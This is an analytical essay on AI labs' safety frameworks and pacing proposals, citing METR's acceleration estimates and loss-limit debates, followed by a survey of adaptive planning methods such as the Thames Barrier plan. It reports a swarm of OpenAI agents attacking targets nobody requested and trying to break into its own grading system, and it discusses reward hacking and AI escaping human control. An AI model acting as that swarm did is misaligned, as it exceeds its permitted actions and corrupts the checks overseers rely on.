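The retired goal should worry readers most. It was to check systematically that training and behaviour matched Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave. Anthropic did much of this, but admitted that it hadn't tested its own safety arguments against deliberately misaligned models as extensively as it had intended. That testing belonged to the half of the goal about assessing models' behaviour, where Anthropic had expressed high confidence in everything except interpretability, the study of a model's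 inner workings. It did manage the interpretability part. It also stopped routinely checking training data, because the checks found nothing that other reviews hadn't caught.

Anthropic's rule is to try not to weaken a goal simply because it couldn't achieve it. It said it retired this one for a different reason, to think about which alignment goals were most effective. That may be true, but the change left the Roadmap with no dated alignment goals three weeks before Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold for AI that speeds up its own research.

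The capability forecast in Anthropic's Roadmap was also wrong. The company had expected to finish most of its goals by the time AI could automate research, which it thought plausible as soon as early 2027. It declared that threshold met on 10 November 2026, 52 days before its goals for records and attack investigation were due. Neither goal was late, but their due dates had been based on the forecast. Anthropic had written its old promise to pause for exactly this case, in which a company reaches a threshold with unfinished safeguards.

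### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

According to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its first policy. That is accurate for OpenAI, which published a draft of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, but Google DeepMind took longer, publishing its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. By April 2025, both companies had also stated in writing that their safeguards might depend on what other labs did.

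OpenAI's April 2025 version has two capability thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release. At "Critical", the company halts further development until it has defined adequate safeguards. If a rival releases a model at either threshold without comparable protections, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. To do so, it must rigorously confirm that the rival has done this, announce the change, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information that supports this.

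Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework, a model that reaches a "critical capability level" can't go on general release until a governance body finds the safety argument adequate. But the company describes some of the protections as recommendations for the whole industry, and warns that whether it adopts them may depend on whether others do. Unlike OpenAI's framework, this version doesn't set out steps for confirming or announcing a change. A third version, in September 2025, added a level for harmful manipulation and extended safety reviews to some large internal uses of models.

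The frameworks therefore look similar when a rival is known to be careless, and differ most when nobody knows.

| Framework | If a rival clearly lacks safeguards | If rivals' safeguards are unknown |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | May lower its own, under the conditions above | Must keep its own |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | May decline to adopt some protections | Unclear |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No duty to delay, but keeps its company plans | No duty to delay, but keeps its company plans |

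Labs usually know little about each other's unreleased models, so the last column matters more. OpenAI has to prove that its exception applies before it can relax its requirements, while Anthropic has to wait only if it is proven that the conditions for a delay apply. On paper, OpenAI's promise is stronger, but OpenAI can rewrite its framework, and the wording doesn't show how the company will behave when a release is at stake. OpenAI has also broken a more specific promise than any of these.

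### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team aimed to work out within four years how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. Over those four years, OpenAI pledged to give the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured to date.

Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, about ten months into the four-year plan, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". That month Fortune, citing people familiar with the team, reported that the team had never received close to 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests.

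The pledge had no thresholds to misjudge and no rivals to wait for, so neither explains its failure. It was vague about quantities in a way that is easy to miss. "Secured to date" fixed the amount in July 2023, while OpenAI's total went on growing. If the total tripled every year, for illustration, the pledged fifth would have been worth this much of it three years later:

20% ÷ 3³ ≈ 0.7%

The phrase "over the next four years" also let OpenAI put off most of the spending until 2027 without technically breaking its pledge. The company never published how much computing power the team had received, so outsiders found out from people who had left. If OpenAI had pledged a specific number of chip-hours per quarter and published the actual figure each time, the shortfall would have been visible before the end of 2023, while the team still existed.

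## What did labs change when AI began to speed up AI research?

Outsiders learned that OpenAI had given its safety team too little computing power only because people familiar with the team talked to reporters. Anthropic, by contrast, let an outside team examine its data on whether AI had begun to speed up its own development. The worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. AI could then advance faster than any forecast in a long-range plan.

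### The evidence from inside Anthropic

By June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that went into Anthropic's systems, up from low single digits before early 2025. Scientific American reported that the company's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as a few years earlier. Neither figure measures how much faster the models improved, because code is only one part of research and a team can write a lot of it without learning much.

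METR tried to measure the improvement directly. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on training computation, staffing, the use of AI and test scores, including scores for unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

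The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. It uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability together. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, this lets analysts place two models on the same scale even if they never took the same tests. Analysts can add new, harder tests as old ones saturate, but METR warned that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated anyway.

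METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

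The evidence for a speed-up is weakest when other labs are compared. When METR included every developer's models, the speed-up fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have understated its progress, in which case part of the speed-up isn't real, or that other labs may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

METR listed an unusually slow baseline period among the reasons its estimate of the speed-up could be too high, but the baseline was probably not slow. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its own index began to grow about 1.9 times as fast in April 2024, almost exactly when METR's baseline begins. Multiplying the two speed-ups would put the current pace at about 3.6 times that of 2022 and 2023, though this figure is rough because Epoch AI followed the best model from any lab and METR followed one company.

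METR's access also helps show whether Claude Mythos Preview was a one-off step or the start of a faster trend, which outsiders couldn't tell in the spring. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone who looks only at public models can still argue that progress jumped at Mythos and then returned to its old rate. He thinks the scores of unreleased models rule this out. If he is right, a planner with every public score would have reached the wrong conclusion.

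METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and described that judgement as substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. If the 80% applies to the logarithm of a twofold speed-up, AI's contribution is:

2^0.8 ≈ 1.7-fold

This matches the figure that led the AI Futures Project to move its forecasts earlier. AI still could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

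Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and METR disclosed that the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could accelerate other developers. That is a respectable reason, because a careful lab shouldn't publish instructions for faster AI research, but the removals also mean that nobody outside can check the central estimate.

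Anthropic also halted a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached any conclusion. That split would have been one of the most useful numbers for outsiders to have after OpenAI broke its promise to devote a fifth of its computing power to safety.

### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic declared its research threshold met five days after METR published. Zinner describes the two ways to meet it. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, and the company doesn't think its newest model is close. The second is a doubling of the pace of progress, provided that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it and the trend seems likely to lead to still greater acceleration. Anthropic can count a doubling that it either observes or expects, and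 it relied on one it expected.

Anthropic had been near the threshold for months. In its August Risk Report, it wrote that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at Anthropic and METR leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

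No measurement could have settled that argument, because 1.97 and 2 differ by only 1.5%, while the uncertainty in METR's later estimate ran from 1.5 to 2.8. If the rule required an observed doubling, the company would be left arguing over small differences in the estimate while progress continued.

Observation also comes late, because benchmark scores reveal faster progress only after the research behind them is finished. In October Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened, and a week later it added that this had happened before. So acting on a forecast was the right choice, but the forecast stays private. The company didn't disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and its redactions kept METR from publishing the forecasts it had seen. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a lab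 expects no acceleration or just prefers not to expect any.

Meeting the threshold requires Anthropic to carry out the security research, record-keeping and outside reviews in its policy. It must also use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems, and systematically assess its models' alignment. None of this requires the company to slow down, because in February it had dropped its promise to pause. On 10 November it was still "evaluating the implications". Three weeks later, its chief executive announced measures that did slow it down, but he did so in an essay rather than under the policy.

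### Amodei's case for pacing

In September, Dario Amodei had begun arguing for "pacing" AI, which means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting training or technical progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. Second, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. Some agents had sacrificed themselves for the group, and the swarm had tried to break into the system that graded its work.

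The incident did little damage, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet by hijacking computers, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. He didn't show how he reached that estimate, so it is better to treat it as an expert's fear than as a forecast.

Amodei also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023. The models were then too weak to deceive, cheat or act coherently in the world, so nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels would greatly reduce the risk if labs spent it on alignment. The evidence that shortened his forecast also made a delay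 more useful, so it changed his plan without changing his goal.

His plan had three steps, of which Anthropic committed to only the first on its own:

1. Labs give outside evaluators ongoing access close to that of employees.
2. Labs and governments in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

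The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September, supported similar steps across the industry. It contains no penalties, so a lab that ignores it risks only its reputation. In October, Anthropic filed for its stock market listing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the company would accept the evaluators but leave the rest until the whole industry moved. He also thought Anthropic was telling investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it succeeded in using AI to improve AI.

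Amodei went further in his second essay, on 30 November, proposing five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He also announced that Anthropic was voluntarily taking some first steps.

### Evaluators who stay

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with nearly the same access to a lab as an employee. The idea comes from banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Embedded evaluators can check how a model is trained, not only the finished model, and report whether the lab has kept its promises. Without them, outsiders could not verify whether a lab is following a limit on how it uses its models internally.

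*An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes Anthropic's arrangement, which gives access to six METR employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

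OpenAI followed Anthropic by about a month, which gives some support to Amodei's claim that good practices spread between labs. OpenAI uses more organizations, so a single evaluator's mistake or conflict of interest matters less, while Anthropic gives one organization deeper access. Both companies kept control over what the public can read, and METR's November assessment shows how much redaction can remove. The value of either arrangement will depend on how narrowly the companies interpret their right to redact. METR acknowledged that criticizing a company's redactions could affect its future access, so even an evaluator that can't be vetoed has a reason to soften its criticism.

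### Fourteen days and six weeks

As its first measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making later models more capable. The company describes this wait as an experiment. Amodei proposes that the law require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend substantially.

A waiting period covers every use of the newest model in capability research, so nobody has to decide which tasks are dangerous. Labs have used AI for years on mundane tasks that nobody considers dangerous, such as writing code to filter data. At the other extreme, a model could build its successor with no human involvement. Banning all use of AI in research would stop the harmless work too, and banning only the extreme case would take effect when it was nearly too late.

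The wait slows research by less than its length, because researchers can go on using the previous model. The time lost is:

days lost = length of wait × (1 − speed with the old model ÷ speed with the new one)

Suppose the old model makes research 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI. The table shows the days lost per model if the new one raises that to 1.7 or 3 times. These speeds are illustrative.

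| Length of wait | New model gives 1.7 times | New model gives 3 times |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | under 2 days | 7 days |
| 60 days | 7 days | 30 days |
| 90 days | 11 days | 45 days |

The rule burdens a lab little while each model is only slightly better at research than the last, but heavily once models improve in large jumps. This makes sense because the rule is meant to slow large jumps. It also means a lab will be most tempted to end its experiment with the rule when it starts to work.

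Anthropic announced four models in its Mythos series between 7 April and 9 November 2026, about one every 72 days. At that pace, a 14-day wait would keep the newest model out of capability research for about a fifth of the time. A 90-day wait would always keep it out, because the next model would arrive before the wait ended.

The other measure is a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining the next model, from November to January. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the day of the announcement. Investors apparently didn't expect the measures to cost much, though share prices can rise for many reasons. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Delaying a release protects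 the public from misuse, but the lab can still use the model in its own research. Delaying pretraining slows the next model directly, though staff can use the time to find better ways to train it.

### The dispute over what to limit

In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that labs agree on common limits to how capable their models could become and promise not to cross each one until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. He suggested basing the limits on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each limit would stay in place until safety research had caught up, whereas a waiting period ends on a set date even if nobody has learned anything.

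Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, after the first stage of training. The model gives a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the one that actually came next. Researchers often convert this to perplexity:

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the right word a probability of 25% would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. Loss has stayed informative while benchmarks have saturated, because ordinary text always contains something harder to predict.

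Pachocki published loss figures for 13 OpenAI models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The fitted lines imply a fall of about 0.12 in the nine months after February, more than in the previous four years combined. METR's study of Anthropic, which used a different measure, also points to a faster trend in 2026. OpenAI's figures cover only code, so the change in other subjects may be larger or smaller.

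A limit on loss has a clear advantage over the limits on training computation that lawmakers have written so far, because it would catch improvements in training methods. California's threshold misses most of Anthropic's 2026 models because better methods get more from each operation. For this reason, a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thought loss a much better basis for pacing than computation, though perhaps not the ideal one.

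Pachocki himself named four problems with the proposal, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) list in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. Labs can't easily compare their loss figures. A given loss doesn't correspond to any particular dangerous ability, and it doesn't reflect progress outside pretraining. Nobody knows the lowest loss that any model could reach, so nobody knows how much room a limit leaves.

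Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, stressed the third problem in his reply on 4 December. Loss doesn't measure what a model learns later from reinforcement learning, when it practises tasks for rewards. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Anthropic's models were gaining 15.7 points a year before Mythos Preview, on the company's own version of the index. At that rate, the 22-point gap equals about 1.4 years of progress that a limit on loss would have missed.

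A limit could also make matters worse by encouraging labs to shift their effort to reinforcement learning. Because that stage of training rewards results, a model may learn to get its reward in ways nobody intended, so labs might build models that appear less capable but are harder to trust. Labs could also use the time to find better training methods, then advance suddenly when the limit rose.

Larsen and colleagues add that a determined lab could cheat on a loss cap. A model that never learned to use the letter Z would predict ordinary text badly and still be extremely capable. They still think the cap would do some good as one of several limits, and that it is harder to manipulate than a promise to write a convincing safety argument because it at least involves a number.

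Loss doesn't saturate easily, but it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. A capability index does, though it depends on benchmarks that saturate. A limit triggered by either measure would be harder to evade than a limit based on only one. Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" leaves room for this, and Kaplan wants to collaborate on shared measures. Kaplan also published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply, after OpenAI had given competitors a view of its progress. Neither proposal yet includes a precise safety milestone, and without one the labs would have nothing definite to wait for.

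### Too small, or too risky to do alone

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, thinks the 14-day wait is close to worthless. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that AI will be six generations away from escaping human control once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would then delay that escape by 84 days. He assumes no progress happens during the waits, which he rightly calls optimistic. At the illustrative speeds above, a lab would lose about 10 days of research over six waits if each model were only slightly better than the last, and 42 days if each doubled the speed.

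Häggström's arithmetic is a fair objection to the claim that a 14-day wait will gain much time, but a weaker objection to the wait as a first step. The wait establishes that a lab can keep its newest model out of capability research, and embedded evaluators can check whether it does. If that works, a government could lengthen the wait without inventing a new rule. But Häggström's main complaint is moral. Amodei considers 60 to 90 days appropriate for everyone but won't adopt it unless rivals do, whereas Häggström thinks a company that may be on course to destroy the world should take any delay it can get.

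Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the strategy behind the measures. Amodei wants Anthropic to lead the field so that its good practices spread, but Mowshowitz replies that leading also encourages everyone else to race. He agrees with much of the proposed law, including Amodei's view that states should generally remain free to pass stricter rules and that complying with the law shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits. He has a deeper doubt about Amodei's belief that careful work can make the risks very small, which he thinks Amodei asserts without argument.

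Amodei opposes a halt because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the benefits are large. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, but he doesn't specify what evidence would lead it to that conclusion. He answers the objection that slowing down helps China by arguing that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. He supports three bills in Congress that mainly concern controls on advanced chips.

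How far a lead can go is a matter of simple arithmetic. Suppose one side is L months ahead and slows to a fraction f of its rival's speed. The rival catches up after L ÷ (1 − f) months. In that time the leader makes f × L ÷ (1 − f) months of progress. The difference is the time it has gained:

L ÷ (1 − f) − f × L ÷ (1 − f) = L

The leader gains as many months as its lead, however much it slows. With an eight-month lead, it could work at half speed for sixteen months or stop for eight, and would gain eight months either way. This assumes that the rival keeps its own pace. Chip controls that slow the rival, or an agreement, would add time.

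The result partly supports both sides. A lab with any lead can absorb a delay as short as Anthropic's, so fear of rivals is a weak excuse for doing nothing. But Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, and a lead of less than a year can't provide that without help from the other side. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, makes the same point about a longer slowdown. The AI Futures Project, for which he writes, thinks many years of slowdown are needed to make the risk very small, and that America's lead over China is nowhere near that long.

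Lifland's group therefore wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and persuade China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the group would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing. The White House has already agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A pause could help or hurt the talks, because it would show commitment but also use up the lead that gives China a reason to bargain.

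## Which planning methods are built to be revised?

The proposals for pacing AI still give labs no definite milestone to wait for. Similarly, most long-range plans set goals and dates without stating what evidence would change them. Planners in the oil industry, the US Army and water management have developed methods to fix this. Most of these methods rely on signposts, which are things an organization monitors because a change in them would show that a key assumption is failing. A trigger is the value of a signpost at which an agreed action starts.

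We can compare the methods using the example of an invented regulator. Its five-year plan assumes that its evaluators can test each new frontier model before the next one appears. Testing takes 60 days, and a new model arrives every 120 days. All numbers about the regulator are illustrative.

### Searching a plan for its assumptions

In the late 1980s the US Army was planning up to 30 years ahead by extending current trends into a single most likely future. The end of the Cold War made that look unwise. Researchers at RAND developed an alternative for the Army, which Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, divide into five steps. It starts from an existing plan:

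1. Identify the plan's key assumptions. The regulator's is that testing a model takes less time than the gap between models.
2. Ask what could plausibly break each assumption before the plan ends. Labs could release models faster, or tests could take longer.
3. Define signposts. The regulator can divide testing time by the gap between models, which gives a workload ratio of 60 ÷ 120 = 0.5. When the ratio passes 1, a single team falls behind.
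4. Define shaping actions, which make an assumption less likely to fail, or more likely if the failure would be welcome. The regulator could press labs to leave a minimum gap between releases.
5. Define hedging actions, which prepare the organization for a failure. The regulator could sign standby contracts with outside testers.

For the fifth step, Dewar and colleagues recommend inventing a plausible world in which the assumption has already failed, then replanning for that world. Planners then look for actions they can take now to keep important options open.

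The method depends on finding the right assumptions, but few organizations write theirs down, so planners have to work them out from documents, interviews and observation. According to the summary of RAND's later book *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), many unwelcome surprises come from assumptions that leaders had forgotten they were making. The method also works poorly on a vague plan with no budget, because nobody has yet made the hard choices that reveal what the plan depends on.

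Organizations also need to test the assumptions they write down. Britain's 2011 influenza strategy stated that containing a new virus was almost certainly impossible, but officials never finished the briefing on South Korea that would have tested the claim.

### Scenarios at Shell

The invented world in the fifth step resembles those used in scenario planning, which the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell made famous. Dewar and colleagues use Shell to illustrate three of their steps. In the early 1970s most oil companies forecast steady growth in demand for cheap oil. Pierre Wack and other planners at Shell separated the forces that were already certain to affect the market from those that were uncertain. They wrote a few consistent stories about the future, including one in which producing countries limited output and prices rose sharply, and asked managers what they would do in each.

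In October 1973 Arab producers cut output and imposed an embargo, and the oil price roughly quadrupled within a few months. Shell's managers had at least discussed such a world. Wack wanted to change what managers thought possible, and he didn't claim to have predicted the date. He judged his first scenarios a failure because they only set out obvious uncertainties and gave managers no basis for decisions.

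Scenario planning uses research and managers' beliefs to produce a few stories about the future and some decisions that make sense in several of them. It doesn't set a trigger for revising the plan. Managers can enjoy the discussion and then carry on as before, or choose the middle story because it feels safe. Vivid detail also makes a story more convincing, although each added detail makes it less likely to come true exactly. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* has the same strength and weakness. It helps readers imagine AI taking over AI research very quickly, but it can't show how likely that is.

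Most of the evidence that scenarios helped Shell comes from the company's own planners, who are remembered for the scenario that came true.

### Running a plan through many futures

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND replaced the handful of stories with a computer model. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) describes a method that uses computation to improve decisions without trying to improve predictions. It combines assumption-based planning, scenarios and two kinds of quantitative analysis.

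RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes a four-step planning cycle. Decision-makers and analysts first agree on goals and possible policies. A computer then calculates how each policy would perform in a large number of plausible futures. Next, analysts look for the conditions under which a policy does badly. Finally, decision-makers either improve the policy and start again or weigh the remaining trade-offs. The cycle ends when a policy performs acceptably in most of the futures.

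One common measure is regret, the difference between a policy's result in some future and the best result any policy could have achieved there. The table shows three of the regulator's options in three futures. Each cell gives the total cost over two years in millions of euros, including harm from models that nobody tested in time, with regret in brackets.

| Option | Workload ratio stays at 0.5 | Ratio doubles every 18 months | Ratio doubles every 9 months | Largest regret |
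|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep one team | 10 (0) | 50 (25) | 90 (50) | 50 |
| Hire a second team now | 25 (15) | 25 (0) | 40 (0) | 15 |
| Sign standby contracts | 13 (3) | 30 (5) | 50 (10) | 10 |

Standby contracts have the smallest worst-case regret, but they aren't the best choice in any of the three futures, so a planner who prepared only for the most likely one would never choose them.

This result ignores how likely each future is. If the regulator thinks the two faster futures are equally likely, a second team has the lower average cost once the chance of a steady ratio falls below about 38%. Robust decision making postpones the argument about probabilities until people can see which ones matter. Here, they only need to judge whether the chance of a steady ratio is above or below about 38%.

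The method needs a model of the problem, so it can't identify risks that the model leaves out. This is a serious limit for AI because nobody can reliably estimate the cost of an untested AI model. Seven American states have used the method to look for ways to protect their water supplies from the Colorado River, where engineers have good models of flows and reservoirs. Its practitioners say its effectiveness still needs a fuller evaluation.

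### Drawing the routes in advance

A planner with several options also needs to know when to move from one to the next. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) addresses this by combining two earlier approaches, one of which grew out of assumption-based planning.

Planners first state their objectives precisely enough to tell when an action stops meeting them. Haasnoot and colleagues call that point an adaptation tipping point and its timing the action's "sell-by date". The date varies by scenario and need only be roughly right, for example 50 years on average, 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest. Planners then draw the actions as lines on a diagram like a metro map. Each line ends where its action stops working, and interchanges show which other actions are still available. A scorecard lists the costs and side effects of each route.

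In the paper's example, the current policy starts to miss its targets after four years. Actions A and D would then work for the rest of the century in every scenario. Action B would last only about five more years, and action C would fail in only one scenario. A decision-maker can gamble on C and switch to A, B or D if that scenario occurs.

Planners then commit to the first steps and set signposts and triggers for the later ones. When conditions reach a trigger, planners may defend the plan, adjust it, exploit an opportunity or, if its critical assumptions have clearly failed, reassess the whole plan.

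The usefulness of a pathways map depends on whether the organization can still switch between paths. An early choice can rule out a later one without anyone noticing, even though the map still shows it as an option. The method also needs an agreed limit, such as a flood safety standard, and many AI plans don't have one.

### The Thames plan in operation

The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which England's Environment Agency published in 2012, has used pathways long enough to have a track record. According to the agency's ten-year monitoring review, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), the defences protect 1.42 million people and homes worth £321 billion. They are mainly 330 kilometres of walls and embankments and the Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates in east London that closes against storm tides.

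The barrier can't close on every high tide. Frequent closures leave too little time for maintenance, so the agency set a limit of 50 closures a year on average. As the sea rises, the barrier will reach that limit unless landowners and the agency raise the walls upstream so that higher tides can pass safely without a closure.

The agency fixes the height of each upgrade and adjusts the date. For example, 18 cm of further sea-level rise would take 50 years at 3.6 mm a year, the local average since 1990. It would take about 17 years at 10.5 mm a year, the average rate implied by the agency's current high projection for 1990 to 2100. Engineers can therefore design the same wall for either rate, and a new forecast changes only when they must finish it.

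The Environment Agency tracks ten indicators for its Thames Estuary plan, including sea level, river flows, the condition of the flood walls, barrier closures, population and public attitudes to flood risk. It checks them every five years and revises the plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. The first check, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), found that the sea rose by about 4.5 mm a year between 1999 and 2014, slightly faster than the plan had projected.

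The first full revision came out in April 2023, a year later than intended. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists the new dates. The agency moved the deadline for raising the upstream walls from 2065 to 2050 and the deadline for deciding the barrier's future from 2050 to 2040. It also now estimates that planning the downstream upgrades will take 10 to 15 years, up from 5. Those upgrades are still due by 2040, so planning has to start between 2025 and 2030 instead of in 2035.

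Part of the change in the upstream date came from a better method of predicting closures. The agency had predicted them from a single figure, the average height of the highest regular tides. Brand and Haigh, in *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*, describe a simulation that also accounts for storm surges, long tidal cycles, river flow and errors in tide forecasts, and credit it with bringing the date forward by 15 years.

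The number of closures had given no clear warning. Up to 2020 the agency found no statistically significant increase, because the number varies so much from year to year. In the winter of 2013–14 closures reached 50 for the first time, and London's mayor, Boris Johnson, called for a review, as reported in Carbon Brief's *Thames Barrier’s extraordinary year prompts government to reconsider long term flood plans* (2014). But according to Carbon Brief, 38 of the first 43 closures that season were because of swollen rivers, and only five were because of high tides. Because the limit is an average, one wet winter didn't trigger an upgrade meant to deal with rising sea levels. The plan proposes to stop using the barrier against river floods by 2035, which would also make the number of closures a better measure of high tides.

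The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* describes seven possible designs, including an upgraded barrier, land set aside to store floodwater, and new barriers at two sites downstream. The agency also intends to secure the right to the land for all seven until it chooses one in 2040. This is expensive where land is scarce, but without it the later routes on the map would no longer be possible.

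In August 2026 the plan's dates came into doubt again. Senior officials had told ministers that the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060, rather than in 2070, because its gates were closing more often than expected, according to a Financial Times report that The Greenwich Wire (2026) summarizes. Because a replacement could take 30 years to build, the last safe year for the decision moves from 2040, the plan's deadline, to between 2020 and 2030. If the new barrier is needed by 2050, the decision is already six years late, and even a 2060 date would make it due three years before the next full revision of the plan. The agency says it is assessing options, including replacement, and it had already promised to reassess them all by 2030.

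Rosanes adds in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner* that officials expect 50 closures a year by 2035. If that is an average, the estimated date for reaching the limit has moved from 2065 to 2050 to 2035. In 2012 the agency thought it had 53 years, and now it may have nine. Of the 44 years lost, 14 are due to time passing and 30 to the revised estimates.

The Thames plan shows that a public body can move its dates without reopening its goals. But signposts don't solve the problem of getting the owners of riverside walls to rebuild them, which takes much longer than changing a date. The agency maintains only 12% of the fixed defences, or 39% by length, and Rosanes reports doubts inside the agency about whether the upstream plans are feasible when so many landowners have to take part.

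### How much anyone knows about whether the methods work

Dewar and colleagues acknowledged that their method was unproven. They argued that short-term results cannot show whether a planning method works, and that following one plan for years cannot either unless a rival plan runs in parallel. They proposed a weaker test, whether planners find the method useful, and reported that Army planners did. This is weak evidence, because people who have spent months on an exercise rarely say it was useless.

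Twenty years later, Haasnoot and colleagues quoted the same passage and faced the same problem. They applied their method on paper to a decision the Dutch government was then working on, about water management in the Rhine delta. They concluded that the approach deserved further testing, and a paper exercise can't support a stronger conclusion.

Britain published its influenza strategy in 2011 and its Thames flood plan in 2012, which allows a rough comparison. The Thames plan had indicators and review dates, and the agency responsible has since changed its most important deadlines. The influenza strategy had no expiry date, and officials didn't revise it before Covid-19 arrived. But the Thames plan had other advantages, because sea level is easy to measure and rises slowly, and a single agency was clearly responsible. The comparison supports the modest claim that scheduled reviews make revision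 more likely. It can't show that the revised plan will prevent more flooding, which may remain unknown for decades.

### The regulator's last safe moment

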